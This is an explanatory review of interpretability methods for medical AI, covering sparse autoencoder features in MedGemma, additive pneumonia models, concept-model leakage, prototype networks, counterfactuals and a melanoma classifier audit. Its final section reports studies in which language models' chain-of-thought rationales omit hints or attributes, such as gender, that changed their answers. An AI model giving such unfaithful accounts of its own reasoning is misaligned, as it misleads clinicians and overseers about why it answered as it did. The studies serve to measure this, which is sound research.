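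The most convincing medical example comes from *PSF-Med*, in which Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) asked vision-language models the same question about a chest radiograph in different words. Depending on the model and the dataset, between 3% and 37% of the answers flipped between yes and no. MedGemma 4B, for example, answered yes when asked whether an X-ray showed a pneumothorax and no when asked about "radiographic evidence of a collapsed lung".

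Researchers collected 158 clear flips in MedGemma's answers and used a sparse autoencoder to find what had changed inside the model. Feature 3818 in layer 17 stood out. For formal questions, its activation was about 280 to 386, and MedGemma tended to answer no. For casual ones, it was below 50, and the model answered yes more readily. The feature didn't simply respond to the word "evidence", because a casual question containing that word produced an activation of only 68.

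When they removed the change in this feature from the reworded question, the balance between yes and no moved 45% of the way back towards the original on average. The answer itself flipped back in 23 of the 158 cases. They then ran the model on 4,407 questions with the feature permanently set to zero:

| Change | Flip rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6% | 78.2% |
| Feature 3818 set to zero | 10.8% | 76.9% |
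| A control feature of similar strength set to zero | 15.4% | 78.1% |
| Every question rewritten in one fixed form | 12.4% | 77.6% |
| Feature 3818 set to zero and questions rewritten | 9.2% | 76.1% |

This intervention shows that the feature is one cause of the flips. There are others, since setting any one of four other features to zero reduced flips by at least 18%. The paper gives flip rates from 6.7% to 18.2% for MedGemma 4B on the same Boston collection, partly because it counts paraphrases in one place and questions in another. The differences within the table are therefore more reliable than the rates themselves.

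The paper also describes MedGemma 4B as built on the language model Gemma 2, which is probably a mistake. Gemma 2 came in sizes of 2, 9 and 27 billion weights, but the autoencoder in the paper's appendix was made for a model with 4 billion, a size Google introduced with Gemma 3. Google had trained the autoencoder on a general-purpose model, and Sadanandan and Behzadan applied it to the medical one. The autoencoder may be good enough for a feature that responds to formal language, but it could easily miss patterns that MedGemma learned only from radiographs.

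Bouzid and colleagues added features to MAIRA-2's activations and compared the new reports with the old ones. They chose 67 features that seemed likely to work, tried them on 7,906 studies, and used GPT-4o to judge the results. About 35% of the reports didn't change. Even with the best feature, only 11.3% of the reports showed the intended change and no others, and unintended changes were more common overall.

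In one case, the researchers strengthened a feature described as notifying someone of findings by telephone. The new report included a small pneumothorax, though the original had ruled one out. The feature therefore influenced the output, but its description poorly predicted its effect. Forcing a feature on at a strength researchers choose is also weaker evidence of the model's normal behaviour than removing one that was already active.

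Sainsbury and colleagues tested whether particular features in FlatASCEND carry what the model has learned about warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting and so raises a laboratory value called INR. They removed features associated with a high INR and checked whether the simulated effect of warfarin became weaker. In all four experiments, the result fell within the range they got by removing random features. They compared against only 10 to 20 random sets, so they may have missed a real effect, but so far these features have only been shown to correlate with the model's output.

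### Do the same features come back?

If the features an autoencoder extracts reflect something real about a model, a second autoencoder trained on the same activations should produce them too. Sainsbury and colleagues trained theirs three times from different random starting points, and counted a feature as recurring if its direction was similar in all three (a cosine similarity above 0.7). Only 21% of features recurred in the layer they studied most closely, compared with 42% at the model's input, where many features each represent a single event, such as one laboratory result. They advise treating individual features as illustrations, not robust biomarkers.

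Language models show similar problems. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites a finding by Paulo and Belrose that training runs share only about 30% of their features. The figure depends heavily on the settings. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64% of the features recurred when the autoencoder kept 64 features active at a time, 56% when it kept 128, and almost none when it kept 256. All three figures come from training on a billion tokens (small units of text, such as pieces of words).

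The features that don't recur may matter less than these numbers suggest. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the stable features carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while each unstable one has little effect. Groups of unstable features often describe the same thing in different ways, just as two maps of a field can agree even if one has axes running north and east and the other has axes running north-east and south-east. This is reassuring about the model, but it doesn't help a doctor whose explanation names only one of these unstable features.

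Korznikov and colleagues compared normal autoencoders with versions whose feature directions or activation patterns they fixed at random values. For interpretability, the random versions scored 0.87 and the normal ones 0.90. For changing the model's output in a targeted way, the random versions scored 0.73 and the normal ones 0.72. A feature with a convincing name may therefore owe little to the autoencoder's training. In the medical studies, Renzulli and colleagues shuffled the names as a control, and Wesp and colleagues randomised the imaging model, but neither control shows that the autoencoder did better than random directions would have.

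Finding the same features across hospitals is a harder test than finding them across random starting points, and there is little evidence on it. The 208-hospital result for FlatASCEND came from an autoencoder trained separately on those records, so it doesn't show that the same features recur elsewhere. Wesp and colleagues kept the scans from three institutions for testing. On those scans, an image's five most active features were nearly as good as the full activations for finding similar images, at least for BiomedParse (a similarity of 0.954 against 0.976). They didn't check whether each feature kept its meaning at those institutions.

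Setting feature 3818 to zero also reduced MedGemma's flips on Spanish radiographs, from 42.4% to 33.8%. But this feature responds to the phrasing of the question, which has little to do with the hospital that took the image.

Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026), in *EXPOSE*, looked for features that reveal where an image came from. They scanned the same prostate cancer samples on two scanners and trained a simple classifier to identify the scanner from an autoencoder's 3,840 features. They removed the features that this classifier relied on most to recognise one of the scanners, then trained another classifier to predict whether the cancer would return within five years.

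On the two scanners, removing 256 features raised the AUROC from 0.693 to 0.696, compared with 0.684 for the original activations without an autoencoder. On four sets of images with unfamiliar preparation or scanning, raising it from 0.609 to 0.622 required removing 3,500 features, and the original activations scored 0.614. These gains are small, and on one of the four sets every version with an autoencoder did worse than the original activations. All the images came from one institution's collection. Since the researchers trained a new classifier after each removal, the experiment doesn't show whether an existing classifier had relied on the scanner.

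### Who can use internal features?

Developers can read a model's weights and internal features because they have access to the activations and can check what they find. Sadanandan and Behzadan used feature 3818 to identify a specific fault, and setting the feature to zero partly repaired it. However, rewriting every question in one fixed form achieved about two thirds of that improvement and reduced accuracy less, without anyone examining the model's internals. Simpler methods are often competitive. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* cites studies in which plain logistic regression beat autoencoder features at detecting concepts and careful prompting beat them at changing a model's behaviour.

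An outside auditor could use internal features in the same way if the manufacturer hands over the model. A hospital that receives only flags and scores cannot use an autoencoder, because it has no access to the model's activations. An auditor who finds a suspicious feature, such as one that responds to a particular scanner, would still need to remove it from the finished tool and compare the outputs with and without it. Finding no such feature would prove little, since most features have no reliable name and the autoencoder's reconstruction leaves out part of the activations.

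The case is much weaker for clinicians. Wesp and colleagues hope that autoencoders will lead to systems whose predictions doctors can inspect and trust, but they leave evaluation by experts to future work. Renzulli and colleagues also say that medical experts still need to check the features' names. In both studies, language models named the features and checked the names, and neither study tested whether doctors make better decisions with a list of active features.

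Suppose the radiologist with the oedema flag saw the most active feature listed beside it as "severe pulmonary oedema with air trapping". This text would be a language model's label for a pattern that might not reappear if someone retrained the autoencoder, though it would sound like a second opinion. She also couldn't tell from the label whether the feature had contributed to the flag.

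## Can a medical model be built so that it needs no separate explanation?

Developers can restrict a model before training so that its calculation stays simple enough for a person to follow, rather than looking for features they can name afterward. Researchers call such a model interpretable by design. For example, an additive model has a separate curve for each input, a concept bottleneck model calculates its diagnosis from named findings, and a prototype network compares parts of an image with stored examples.

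### One curve for every input

Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, trained an additive model to predict which patients with pneumonia would die. They had the records of 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom died, with 46 inputs such as age, temperature and laboratory values. The model calculates

score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₄₆(x₄₆) + ten pair terms

risk of death = 1 / (1 + exp(−score))

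Each f is a curve that turns one input into points, and b is a constant. Training can give each curve almost any shape, whereas logistic regression, an older method, allows only straight lines. A pair term gives points for a combination of two inputs. The software fitted the single curves first, then ranked all 1,035 possible pairs by how much each added and kept the best ten.

The curve for age is flat at −0.27 points from 18 to 50. It crosses zero at about 70, reaches +0.20 at 82 and +0.35 at 86, and then levels off. Suppose a patient's other terms add up to zero and the constant is −2.20, which corresponds to a risk of 10%. The model gives this patient a risk of 7.8% at age 40 and 13.6% at age 86. Because the curve is part of the calculation, no separate method is needed to estimate what age contributed.

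Age also appears in some of the pair terms, so its curve alone doesn't show its full effect. Among patients with cancer, the pair term for age and cancer is highest for the youngest. Such terms can express the interaction that a ranking of important features leaves out. Four numbers would completely describe each of the sepsis models A, B and C: a constant, one for lactate, one for blood pressure and one for the two together.

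A model becomes harder to read as its number of terms grows. Caruana and colleagues trained a second model on 195,901 hospital patients to predict who would return within 30 days, and it has 4,456 terms. For one patient with a predicted risk of 93%, they list the six terms that raised the score most, all of them drugs, mainly for cancer. These add up to 1.54 points, which multiplies the odds by about 4.7 (the paper says they triple them). But raising the risk from the average of 8.9% to 93% takes about 4.9 points, so more than two thirds of the increase came from unlisted terms, which a doctor could look up but probably wouldn't.

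The pair terms can also be hard to read. *BAM* (Koike, 2026) argues that the maps learned by common additive models have such irregular contours and sharp local jumps that nobody can check them against medical or other expert knowledge. It restricts each map to one simple hill-like shape and reports accuracy on six datasets close to that of the unrestricted models.

### Why asthma seemed to protect patients

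In the pneumonia model, having asthma lowers the predicted risk of death. Researchers had found the same pattern in the mid-1990s, when a large project compared several kinds of model for deciding which pneumonia patients doctors could safely treat at home. On one dataset, neural networks reached an AUROC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. But a less accurate program that learned readable rules produced the rule that patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying.

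The rule linking asthma to a lower risk of death from pneumonia matched the data. Pneumonia patients with a history of asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A tool that classed them as low-risk could have led doctors to send them home without the care that had lowered their risk.

The project's researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, and they knew several ways to correct it. They rejected the networks anyway because they couldn't tell what else needed correcting. If pregnant women also received more aggressive treatment, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. They used logistic regression instead, where anyone can change the weight for asthma by hand.

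The 2015 additive model can be repaired in the same way. Its curves revealed two more suspicious patterns, with chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowering the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also get earlier or more aggressive care, but leave this for others to investigate.

The model showed the pattern, but explaining it took knowledge of how hospitals treat patients with asthma. None of the 46 inputs records intensive care, so nobody could have found the reason by reading the model. Caruana and colleagues suggest deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. The data don't supply the corrected value, because most of the patients with asthma had received intensive care. A doctor would have to judge how many points asthma should add for a patient who stays at home.

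The fault was unusually easy to spot because doctors expect asthma to make pneumonia more dangerous. A term that was wrong in a plausible direction could easily escape notice. Other oddities come from the records. Some 91% of patients have a recorded heart rate of 0, meaning that staff didn't measure it or assumed it was normal. No patient has a value between 40 and 120, but the model's risk curve still runs across that gap. Predicted risk also jumps at ages 67 and 86. The first jump may be related to retirement and health insurance. The second may reflect how doctors treat the very old, or it may be an artefact.

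Caruana and colleagues warn against reading the curves as causal. Because the inputs are correlated, adding or removing some and retraining the model would change the curves for the others. Whether a curve needs repair depends on what the model is used for. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2022) calls the unrepaired pneumonia model a good one for health insurers, who want to know how many patients will die under the usual care. It becomes dangerous when someone uses it to decide who gets that care.

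### From the image to named findings

Additive models work well for laboratory values because each input already has a name. The last step of the radiograph classifier is also additive, but it sums 1,024 features that nobody can name. A concept bottleneck model replaces such features with findings that people chose in advance.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes the design as two models in sequence. The first, g, turns an image x into a score for each named finding, ĉ = g(x). The second, f, calculates the diagnosis from these scores alone, ŷ = f(ĉ). The radiograph classifier already gives scores for 14 findings, so a developer could add a second model that calculates the probability of heart failure from "enlarged heart", "oedema" and the rest. A radiologist who sees that the score for an enlarged heart is wrong can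 correct it, and the second model then recalculates the diagnosis.

The first step remains an ordinary neural network. The model's output can show that it diagnosed heart failure because it classified the heart as enlarged, but not why it classified the heart that way. This is still progress if radiologists can check the finding for themselves.

Developers can train the two steps separately or together. Training them together means making this total as small as possible:

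λ × error in the findings + error in the diagnosis

A larger λ makes training put more weight on getting the findings right, relative to the diagnosis. If λ is small, the model may use the finding scores to carry any information that improves the diagnosis.

### When a score says more than its name

Suppose, in a fictional example, that a model diagnoses heart failure from one finding, an enlarged heart. Some of the images also show other signs of heart failure, which the developers didn't include as findings. After joint training, the scores for 100 patients look like this:

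| Patients | Heart enlarged | Heart failure | Score for "enlarged heart" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Yes | Yes | 0.95 |
| 10 | Yes | No | 0.75 |
| 10 | No | Yes | 0.25 |
| 40 | No | No | 0.05 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the model classifies the heart's size correctly in all 100 patients. Knowing the size alone would give the correct diagnosis in only 80 of them. But the second step can learn to diagnose all 100 correctly by reporting heart failure for scores of 0.95 and 0.25 and not for 0.75 and 0.05. The score labelled "enlarged heart" therefore also carries information about the other signs. Researchers call this leakage, and *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) classes it as a form of shortcut learning, like the COVID-19 classifiers' use of lettering on the radiographs.

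Leakage makes corrections dangerous. For example, a radiologist reviewing one of the ten patients with an enlarged heart but no heart failure agrees that the heart is enlarged and changes 0.75 to 1. The second step treats 1 like 0.95 and reports heart failure, so her change makes a correct diagnosis wrong.

Parisini and colleagues describe a more serious case, in which a model recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using findings such as the tumour's grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not among the findings. If the model's score for grade also encodes signs of spread, a clinician who corrects the grade changes the recommendation for reasons unrelated to grade.

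One test for leakage is to replace all the scores with the true yes-or-no answers. In the example, accuracy falls from 100% to 80%. Parisini and colleagues say that a fall in accuracy always indicates leakage in such a model, but that leakage can occur without one. Checking only whether the model identifies the findings correctly is far less useful. Using artificial images of simple shapes, they trained two models that both identified every finding and every class correctly. When the true answers were filled in, one model was as accurate as a second step trained on true answers, while the other's accuracy was 0.67 lower.

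They also measure leakage directly, as the extra information that a score carries about the diagnosis:

leakage = I(ĉ, y)/H(y) − I(c, y)/H(y)

H(y) is the uncertainty about the diagnosis y before anyone looks at the finding. I(c, y) is how much of that uncertainty the true finding c removes, and I(ĉ, y) is how much the model's score ĉ removes. Negative results count as zero. In the example, the true size of the heart removes 28% of the uncertainty and the score removes all of it, so the leakage is 0.72. Across models trained on photographs of skin lesions, the measure's correlation with the loss of accuracy in the replacement test was 0.49, compared with 0.84 on one of the artificial datasets, so it is a rougher guide for medical images than for simple shapes.

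*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes tests that take another approach. They give the second step only findings unrelated to the diagnosis and measure how accurate it still is. In the paper's own small example of leakage, a model that classifies people as men or women encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young".

The surest way to prevent leakage is to train the two steps separately and pass only a yes or no for each finding to the second step. The score of 0.75 then becomes "yes". Raising λ also helps, but Parisini and colleagues found that doing so never eliminated leakage, and that training often failed when λ was above about 10.

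A low leakage score doesn't guarantee that a model's findings explain its diagnosis. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares four designs. One of them, ECBM, had almost no leakage (0.0017, against 0.0523 for the standard design) because it predicts the diagnosis from the image and not from its findings. Every finding it lists might be correct and still have played no part in the diagnosis.

### Resemblance to stored parts

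Prototype networks explain an output by comparing the input with stored examples. *The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) discusses one that Barnett and colleagues built in 2021 to tell benign from malignant masses on mammograms. Radiologists had marked the edges of the masses pixel by pixel on some of the training images, and training penalised the network for using anything irrelevant. For a new mammogram, the network highlights a region, compares it with typical edges it has stored, and estimates the probability of cancer from the resemblance. The explanation is roughly "this edge looks like that one", which is close to how radiologists reason.

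A network and a radiologist may mean different things by resemblance, however. A typical prototype network measures it by the distance between two lists of internal features:

d² = (a₁ − p₁)² + (a₂ − p₂)² + …

where a₁, a₂ and so on belong to the new image part and p₁, p₂ and so on to the stored one. Suppose there are only two features, one for how jagged an edge is and one for how grainy the picture is, and the stored part has the values (1, 4). A jagged edge from a less grainy machine has (1, 1), at a distance of 3. A smooth edge from an equally grainy machine has (0, 4), at a distance of 1. A radiologist would say that the two jagged edges are alike, but the network finds the smooth one more similar.

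These numbers are fictional, but the risk is realistic. Grote cites work by Geirhos and colleagues showing that image networks rely more on texture, while people rely more on shape. Seeing the two image parts side by side doesn't show the radiologist which similarity the network used. If the parts differ visibly, she may at least become suspicious. If both have jagged edges and a grainy texture, she will probably assume that the network matched them by their edges.

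Grote also asks whether a comparison built into the last layers is more faithful than one added afterwards, and he finds the distinction between the two unclear. The radiograph classifier supports his doubt, because its class activation map is part of its calculation even though nobody designed the network to be interpretable.

### The case for preferring readable models

*The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) summarises Rudin's proposed rule that nobody should use an opaque model for high-stakes decisions without first demonstrating that no interpretable model can match its accuracy. She thinks opaque models will seldom have an advantage in accuracy when the data are structured and the inputs have natural meanings, as is often true of medical records. Interpretability may also raise accuracy, because people who can read a model notice errors in the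 data and fix them before training the next version. The heart rates of 0 in the pneumonia data are the kind of error she has in mind.

The ethicist Alex London objects that preferring a less accurate model puts patients at risk, and that a blanket preference for such models, without evidence of a compensating benefit, is a "lethal prejudice". Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard reply that accuracy helps patients only if clinicians act sensibly on the output. Experts often reject advice from programs they find opaque, even when following it would give better results. A slightly less accurate tool that doctors use properly could therefore do more good. This is possible, but the argument doesn't establish how often it happens or how much accuracy could be lost before patients were worse off.

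Grote compares interpretable design with two alternatives, explaining a model after the fact and relying on tests of its performance. He judges all three by whether they help models work in new hospitals and help clinicians make good decisions with them. Heatmaps, a type of after-the-fact explanation, show clinicians where to look but not what they should see there. Test results may not carry over from one hospital to another, and they leave the clinician with little to do but defer to the model. He concludes that interpretable design is the most promising approach, because simpler models and built-in medical knowledge help with both goals.

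His preference is conditional. He doubts that a plain regression or decision tree could replace a first-rate image network, so for images he defends mixed designs like the mammogram model. He also grants that nobody had yet shown that such models reduce diagnostic errors. His claim about new hospitals is the weaker part of his argument, because he offers no direct comparison in which an interpretable model held up better than an opaque one. The asthma pattern is a reason for some caution about that claim, since the readable models learned it just as the neural networks presumably had, although people could find and repair it in the readable models.

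### What readability costs in accuracy

On the pneumonia data, the additive model had an AUROC of 0.858, compared with 0.849 and 0.846 for two opaque methods based on decision trees and 0.843 for logistic regression. The comparison leaves out the neural networks of the 1990s, which had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same data, slightly more than the additive model did. For readmission, the additive model and the best opaque method had nearly equal AUROCs, 0.783 and 0.784.

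Newer comparisons on tables of data use stronger competitors. *TabArena*, a public benchmark with datasets from many fields, rates methods with Elo scores, as in chess. A random forest with default settings has a score of 1,000, and a lead of 400 points means winning ten times out of eleven (*TabPFN-3*, 2026). In *TabArena* (2025), the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), an additive model of the kind that Caruana and colleagues used, reached 1,292 at its best. The leading neural network had 1,569, so it should beat the EBM on about 83% of datasets.

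A method can win narrowly, so the size of the errors matters more to a hospital than which method wins. On average, the best method for each dataset had an error 14.4% lower than the EBM's. If error is 1 minus the AUROC, the best method would score about 0.87 where an additive model scores 0.85. Opaque methods have improved since then, so the gap has probably widened. In *TabAbax* (2026), the model Kumo-Tabular leads the benchmark at 1,957, far ahead of TabPFN-2.6, a recent network, at 1,577.

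Additive models do better on other datasets. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) ranks the EBM above XGBoost, a widely used opaque method, on a set of regression problems, which involve predicting a quantity. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) finds additive models competitive on small datasets, but not where the outcome depends on many inputs acting together.

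*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, were best at predicting quantities. For yes-or-no outcomes, which include most diagnoses, no method was consistently best, and the properties of a dataset didn't predict which method would be. A hospital's developers would therefore have to try several before concluding, as Rudin's rule requires, that none is good enough.

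*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) disagrees with Rudin and recommends keeping the more accurate opaque model and explaining it. Its opaque model had an AUROC of 0.917, against 0.900 for an additive model, and curves extracted afterwards from the opaque model predicted nearly as well as the model did. But the additive model used smooth curves called splines, which Caruana and colleagues had found less accurate than their own method, so part of the gap may come from that choice. Also, the fact that the extracted curves predict well doesn't establish that they are faithful to the opaque model.

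The mammogram network's AUROC was about seven points below the radiologists' 0.91. Grote calls this close, which seems generous, and notes that it's unclear how well an unrestricted network would have done. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard report that Rudin and a co-author point to several image studies in which interpretable designs lost little accuracy.

A small apparent loss of accuracy in a concept model can be misleading. Parisini and colleagues report that a newer design, which represents each finding by a long list of numbers instead of one score, often matches the accuracy of unrestricted networks, but their experiments show that it does so largely through leakage. Other designs let the diagnosis draw directly on the image as well as on the findings. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that removing this direct path can reduce accuracy substantially.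 A developer who advertises a concept model for radiographs as being as accurate as an ordinary network should therefore also report its accuracy when the second step receives only a yes or a no for each finding.

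## Does an explanation of the single case give the real reason for it?

Software can explain a single case in three ways. A counterfactual explanation names the smallest change to the patient's data that would have altered the output. A comparison case is a similar past patient. A written rationale is an explanation that a language model generates for its own answer. All three are easy to understand, so people can readily take them for the real reason.

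### The smallest change that alters the output

Suppose a tool f flags a patient x when the score f(x) is above a threshold t. To find a counterfactual, software looks for an altered patient x′ that solves this problem:

minimise d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) ≤ t

It looks for the patient most similar to this one among those the tool would not flag, with similarity measured by the distance d. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses Gower's distance, which divides the change in each input by that input's range and averages the results.

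Anyone can check the result by running the tool on x′, whereas most heatmaps cannot be checked this way. If the flag disappears, this confirms that the tool would not have flagged a patient with those values, whatever happens inside the model.

But there may be many such answers. Suppose a fictional tool for heart disease gives one point for each year of age above 40, one for every 2 mmHg of systolic blood pressure above 100, and one for every 0.1 mmol/L of cholesterol above 4. It flags patients with more than 55 points. A patient aged 60 with a pressure of 150 and a cholesterol of 6.0 has 20 + 25 + 20 = 65 points. If ages range from 40 to 80, pressures from 100 to 180 and cholesterol from 4 to 8, these changes are all equally small:

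| Change | New score | Gower's distance |
|---|---|---|
| Age 50 instead of 60 | 55 | 0.083 |
| Blood pressure 130 instead of 150 | 55 | 0.083 |
| Cholesterol 5.0 instead of 6.0 | 55 | 0.083 |
| Age 55 and blood pressure 140 | 55 | 0.083 |

Two of the four require the patient to become younger. The formula doesn't rank any of them above the others, so software that displays only one has to pick it by some other rule. The answer also depends on how distance is defined. If d is the sum of the squares of the scaled changes, it is smallest when the change is spread over all the inputs, and the closest unflagged patient is 56.7 years old with a blood pressure of 143 and a cholesterol of 5.7.

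Developers can stop counterfactuals from changing a patient's age, but that isn't always enough to make them realistic. *Ethical Considerations on Artificial Intelligence, Health and Health Care* says counterfactuals should also be consistent with physiology and preserve genuine correlations between inputs. A search that changes each input separately could, for example, lower the systolic blood pressure below the diastolic, which no living patient has.

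A counterfactual can show a difference between models that a ranking of important features misses. The sepsis models A, B and C had the same list of reasons, but with an alarm threshold of 25%, correcting either the lactate or the blood pressure stops the alarm in model A, while models B and C require both corrections. The counterfactual distinguishes A from the other two, but not B from C. Even for model A, it gives only part of the reason, because a normal lactate would have prevented the alarm, but the alarm went off because the patient had both high lactate and low blood pressure.

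### Altered photographs of moles

The same search fails on photographs, because tiny changes to many pixels can alter a network's output without being visible to a person. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues therefore trained a second network, a generator, to make changes that look realistic (*Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, 2023).

They audited five classifiers on telling melanoma from harmless skin growths that resemble it. Two were consumer smartphone apps, and one was an early version of a product later approved in Europe. For each photograph, the generator made two altered copies, one that the classifier scored as benign and one that it scored as malignant. The generator was trained to favour copies that stayed close to the original and differed only in ways that changed the score.

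Two dermatologists then independently examined thousands of these pairs without knowing which copy was which. They chose the copy in each pair that looked more like melanoma and described the differences in their own words. Their descriptions put the changes in the pixels into medical terms, which the generator could not have done.

For every classifier, the difference noted most often was darker pigment in the growth. Darker pigment pushed the score towards malignant, as it would for a dermatologist, except when ModelDerm received magnified images of a type missing from its training data. Several classifiers also responded to the number of colours and to irregular pigment patterns, which dermatologists use too.

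But the skin around the growth also mattered. Hair, brown spots and a pink tint all influenced scores, and the tint shifted some classifiers' scores towards benign and others' towards malignant. A heatmap would probably have missed the tint, which covers the whole picture. In *More than skin deep* (University of Washington's Allen School, 2024), Su-In Lee, one of the researchers, says heatmaps are poorly suited to dermatology because the relevant attributes overlap and appear as textures and tones.

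DeGrave and colleagues checked the finding about the tint without using the generator. They shifted the colour of 20,260 photographs by a fixed formula and ran the classifiers again. DeepDerm rated the pinker pictures as more benign, with its output falling by as much as 0.17, while the app Scanoma rated them as more malignant. This matched the results from the altered copies. The check is the most convincing evidence in the audit, but they couldn't repeat it for most of the other attributes, because there is no reliable way to add an irregular pigment pattern, for example, without changing anything else.

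The pairs also helped to explain individual errors. Scanoma classified one benign growth as malignant because of its dark, irregular pigment, and the dermatologists on the team said they would have taken a biopsy too. It misclassified another partly because the surrounding skin lacked prominent grooves. The two errors look the same from the score alone, but only the second suggests a fault in the classifier.

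A single pair would have been much weaker evidence than the thousands the dermatologists examined. When pigment, hair and tint all differ between two copies, nobody can tell from that pair alone which difference changed the score most. The generator also did not separate causes that look alike. Malignant copies often had darker background skin, which could mean that a classifier responds to skin tone, to lighting or to both. DeGrave and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the dermatologists may have missed patterns that people don't notice or have no words for. The researchers also discarded altered copies that failed to change the output or had visible defects, so the audit describes the classifiers only where the method worked.

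Agreement with the dermatologists was a poor guide to a classifier's accuracy. Scanoma agreed with them most about which copy looked malignant, but other classifiers were better at recognising melanoma.

Later work has produced more realistic pictures. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* describes counterfactual images of the retina made with diffusion models, the technique behind many image generators. The software adds lesions to an image of a healthy retina while keeping the patient's own blood vessels and optic disc, and specialists judged the results realistic. But a realistic image may not show what the classifier responds to, because the generator could add all the typical lesions of a disease even if the classifier responds to only one of them.

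### Similar by whose measure?

Comparison cases are familiar to doctors, who often think of earlier patients when they see a new one. To find a comparison case, software again needs a way to measure the distance between patients, and the choice of measure can determine which patient it selects.

Suppose a new patient is 70 years old with a lactate of 4 mmol/L, and the archive holds a 71-year-old with a normal lactate of 1 and a 60-year-old with a lactate of 4. If the software uses the raw values, the 71-year-old is at a distance of 3.2 from the new patient and the 60-year-old at 10, because a difference of one year counts as much as a difference of 1 mmol/L. If it first divides each input by its typical spread, say 15 years and 1.5 mmol/L, the distances become 2.0 and 0.7, and the 60-year-old is closer. A model that ignores age treats the 60-year-old and the new patient as identical.

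The comparison explains the model only if it uses the model's own measure of similarity. For a radiograph, this is usually the distance between internal features, so the radiologist can't tell which similarity the model used, as with prototype networks. A measure she would choose herself, such as the same diagnosis and a similar age, is easier to understand but gives no information about the model.

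A more basic objection is that past images affect the radiograph classifier's score only through training. The classifier doesn't look them up when it calculates a score, and the images that most influenced the relevant weights may not be the ones that resemble this patient. To show that three similar cases caused the flag, an engineer would have to remove them, retrain the network and see whether the flag disappears. With 76,491 training images, removing three would usually change very little.

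Comparison cases are more useful for judging whether to believe the flag. If the software finds the 50 past patients whose images and scores are most similar, and only 18 of them had oedema, the radiologist learns that flags like this one are often wrong. This small test of the tool's accuracy depends on the quality of the labels. It also works only if the software shows all 50 cases, because three hand-picked cases with oedema would give the opposite impression.

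### Testing a written rationale with a hint

Written rationales look most like the explanation a colleague would give. Many language models write out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. The text may describe what produced the answer, or it may be a persuasive argument for an answer that came about in another way. Reading it won't settle the question, so researchers intervene:

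1. They ask the model a question and record the answer.
2. They ask again with one addition, such as a hint that a particular option is correct, or with one patient attribute changed.
3. They pick out the questions on which the answer changed.
4. They check whether the rationales for those answers mention the addition.

Suppose a hint changes 30 of 100 answers, and the rationales for 9 of those 30 mention the hint. The acknowledgement rate is therefore 30%, and the other 21 rationales omit a cause that changed the answer. The 70 unchanged answers don't count because the hint didn't alter them. If asking the same question twice would change a few answers even without a hint, researchers also need to repeat the questions without one, count the changes, and subtract them.

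Turpin and colleagues made this kind of test well known in 2023 with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. As Young (2026) describes in *Lie to Me*, they added misleading cues to general reasoning problems, for instance by always putting the right answer in the same position in the worked examples. The cues swayed the models' answers but didn't appear in the rationales.

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) give a similar example. They asked GPT-3.5 to choose between two applicants for a nursing job. It chose the woman in 74% of trials. When they swapped the applicants' genders, it chose the other applicant, who was now the woman, in 70%. Its explanations cited age, traits and skills but never gender.

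Matton and colleagues turn this into a general measure. For every concept in a question, they estimate how much changing it alters the model's answers and how often the explanations cite it as a reason. They define faithfulness as the correlation between the two, so it is high when the explanations mostly cite the concepts that affect the answers. In the nursing example, gender has a large effect but the explanations never cite it, which lowers the correlation. They also found that newer models made misleading claims about the evidence behind their answers to some medical questions.

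Developers have since trained reasoning models, which write much longer chains of thought. Chen and colleagues reported in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged only 25% of the hints that had influenced it, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young repeated the test with 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions on general knowledge and advanced science. The share of hints acknowledged ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, so newer models can do much better. Training method and model family predicted the share better than model size.

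A keyword search found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only about 28.6% of the final answers, so a doctor who sees only a short final explanation may miss something in the model's longer working. These rates also depend on the counting method. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

### Rationales for medical answers

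Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, applied the hint test to 100 questions from MedQA, a collection in the style of the US medical licensing examination. They added a hint naming a wrong option, such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B". The companies have since released newer models, but this report has no comparable medical result for them.

| Model | Answers that switched to the wrong option | Fall in accuracy | Explanations that mentioned the hint |
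|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 72% | 65 points | Almost none |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 77% | 69 points | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82% | 74 points | Almost none |

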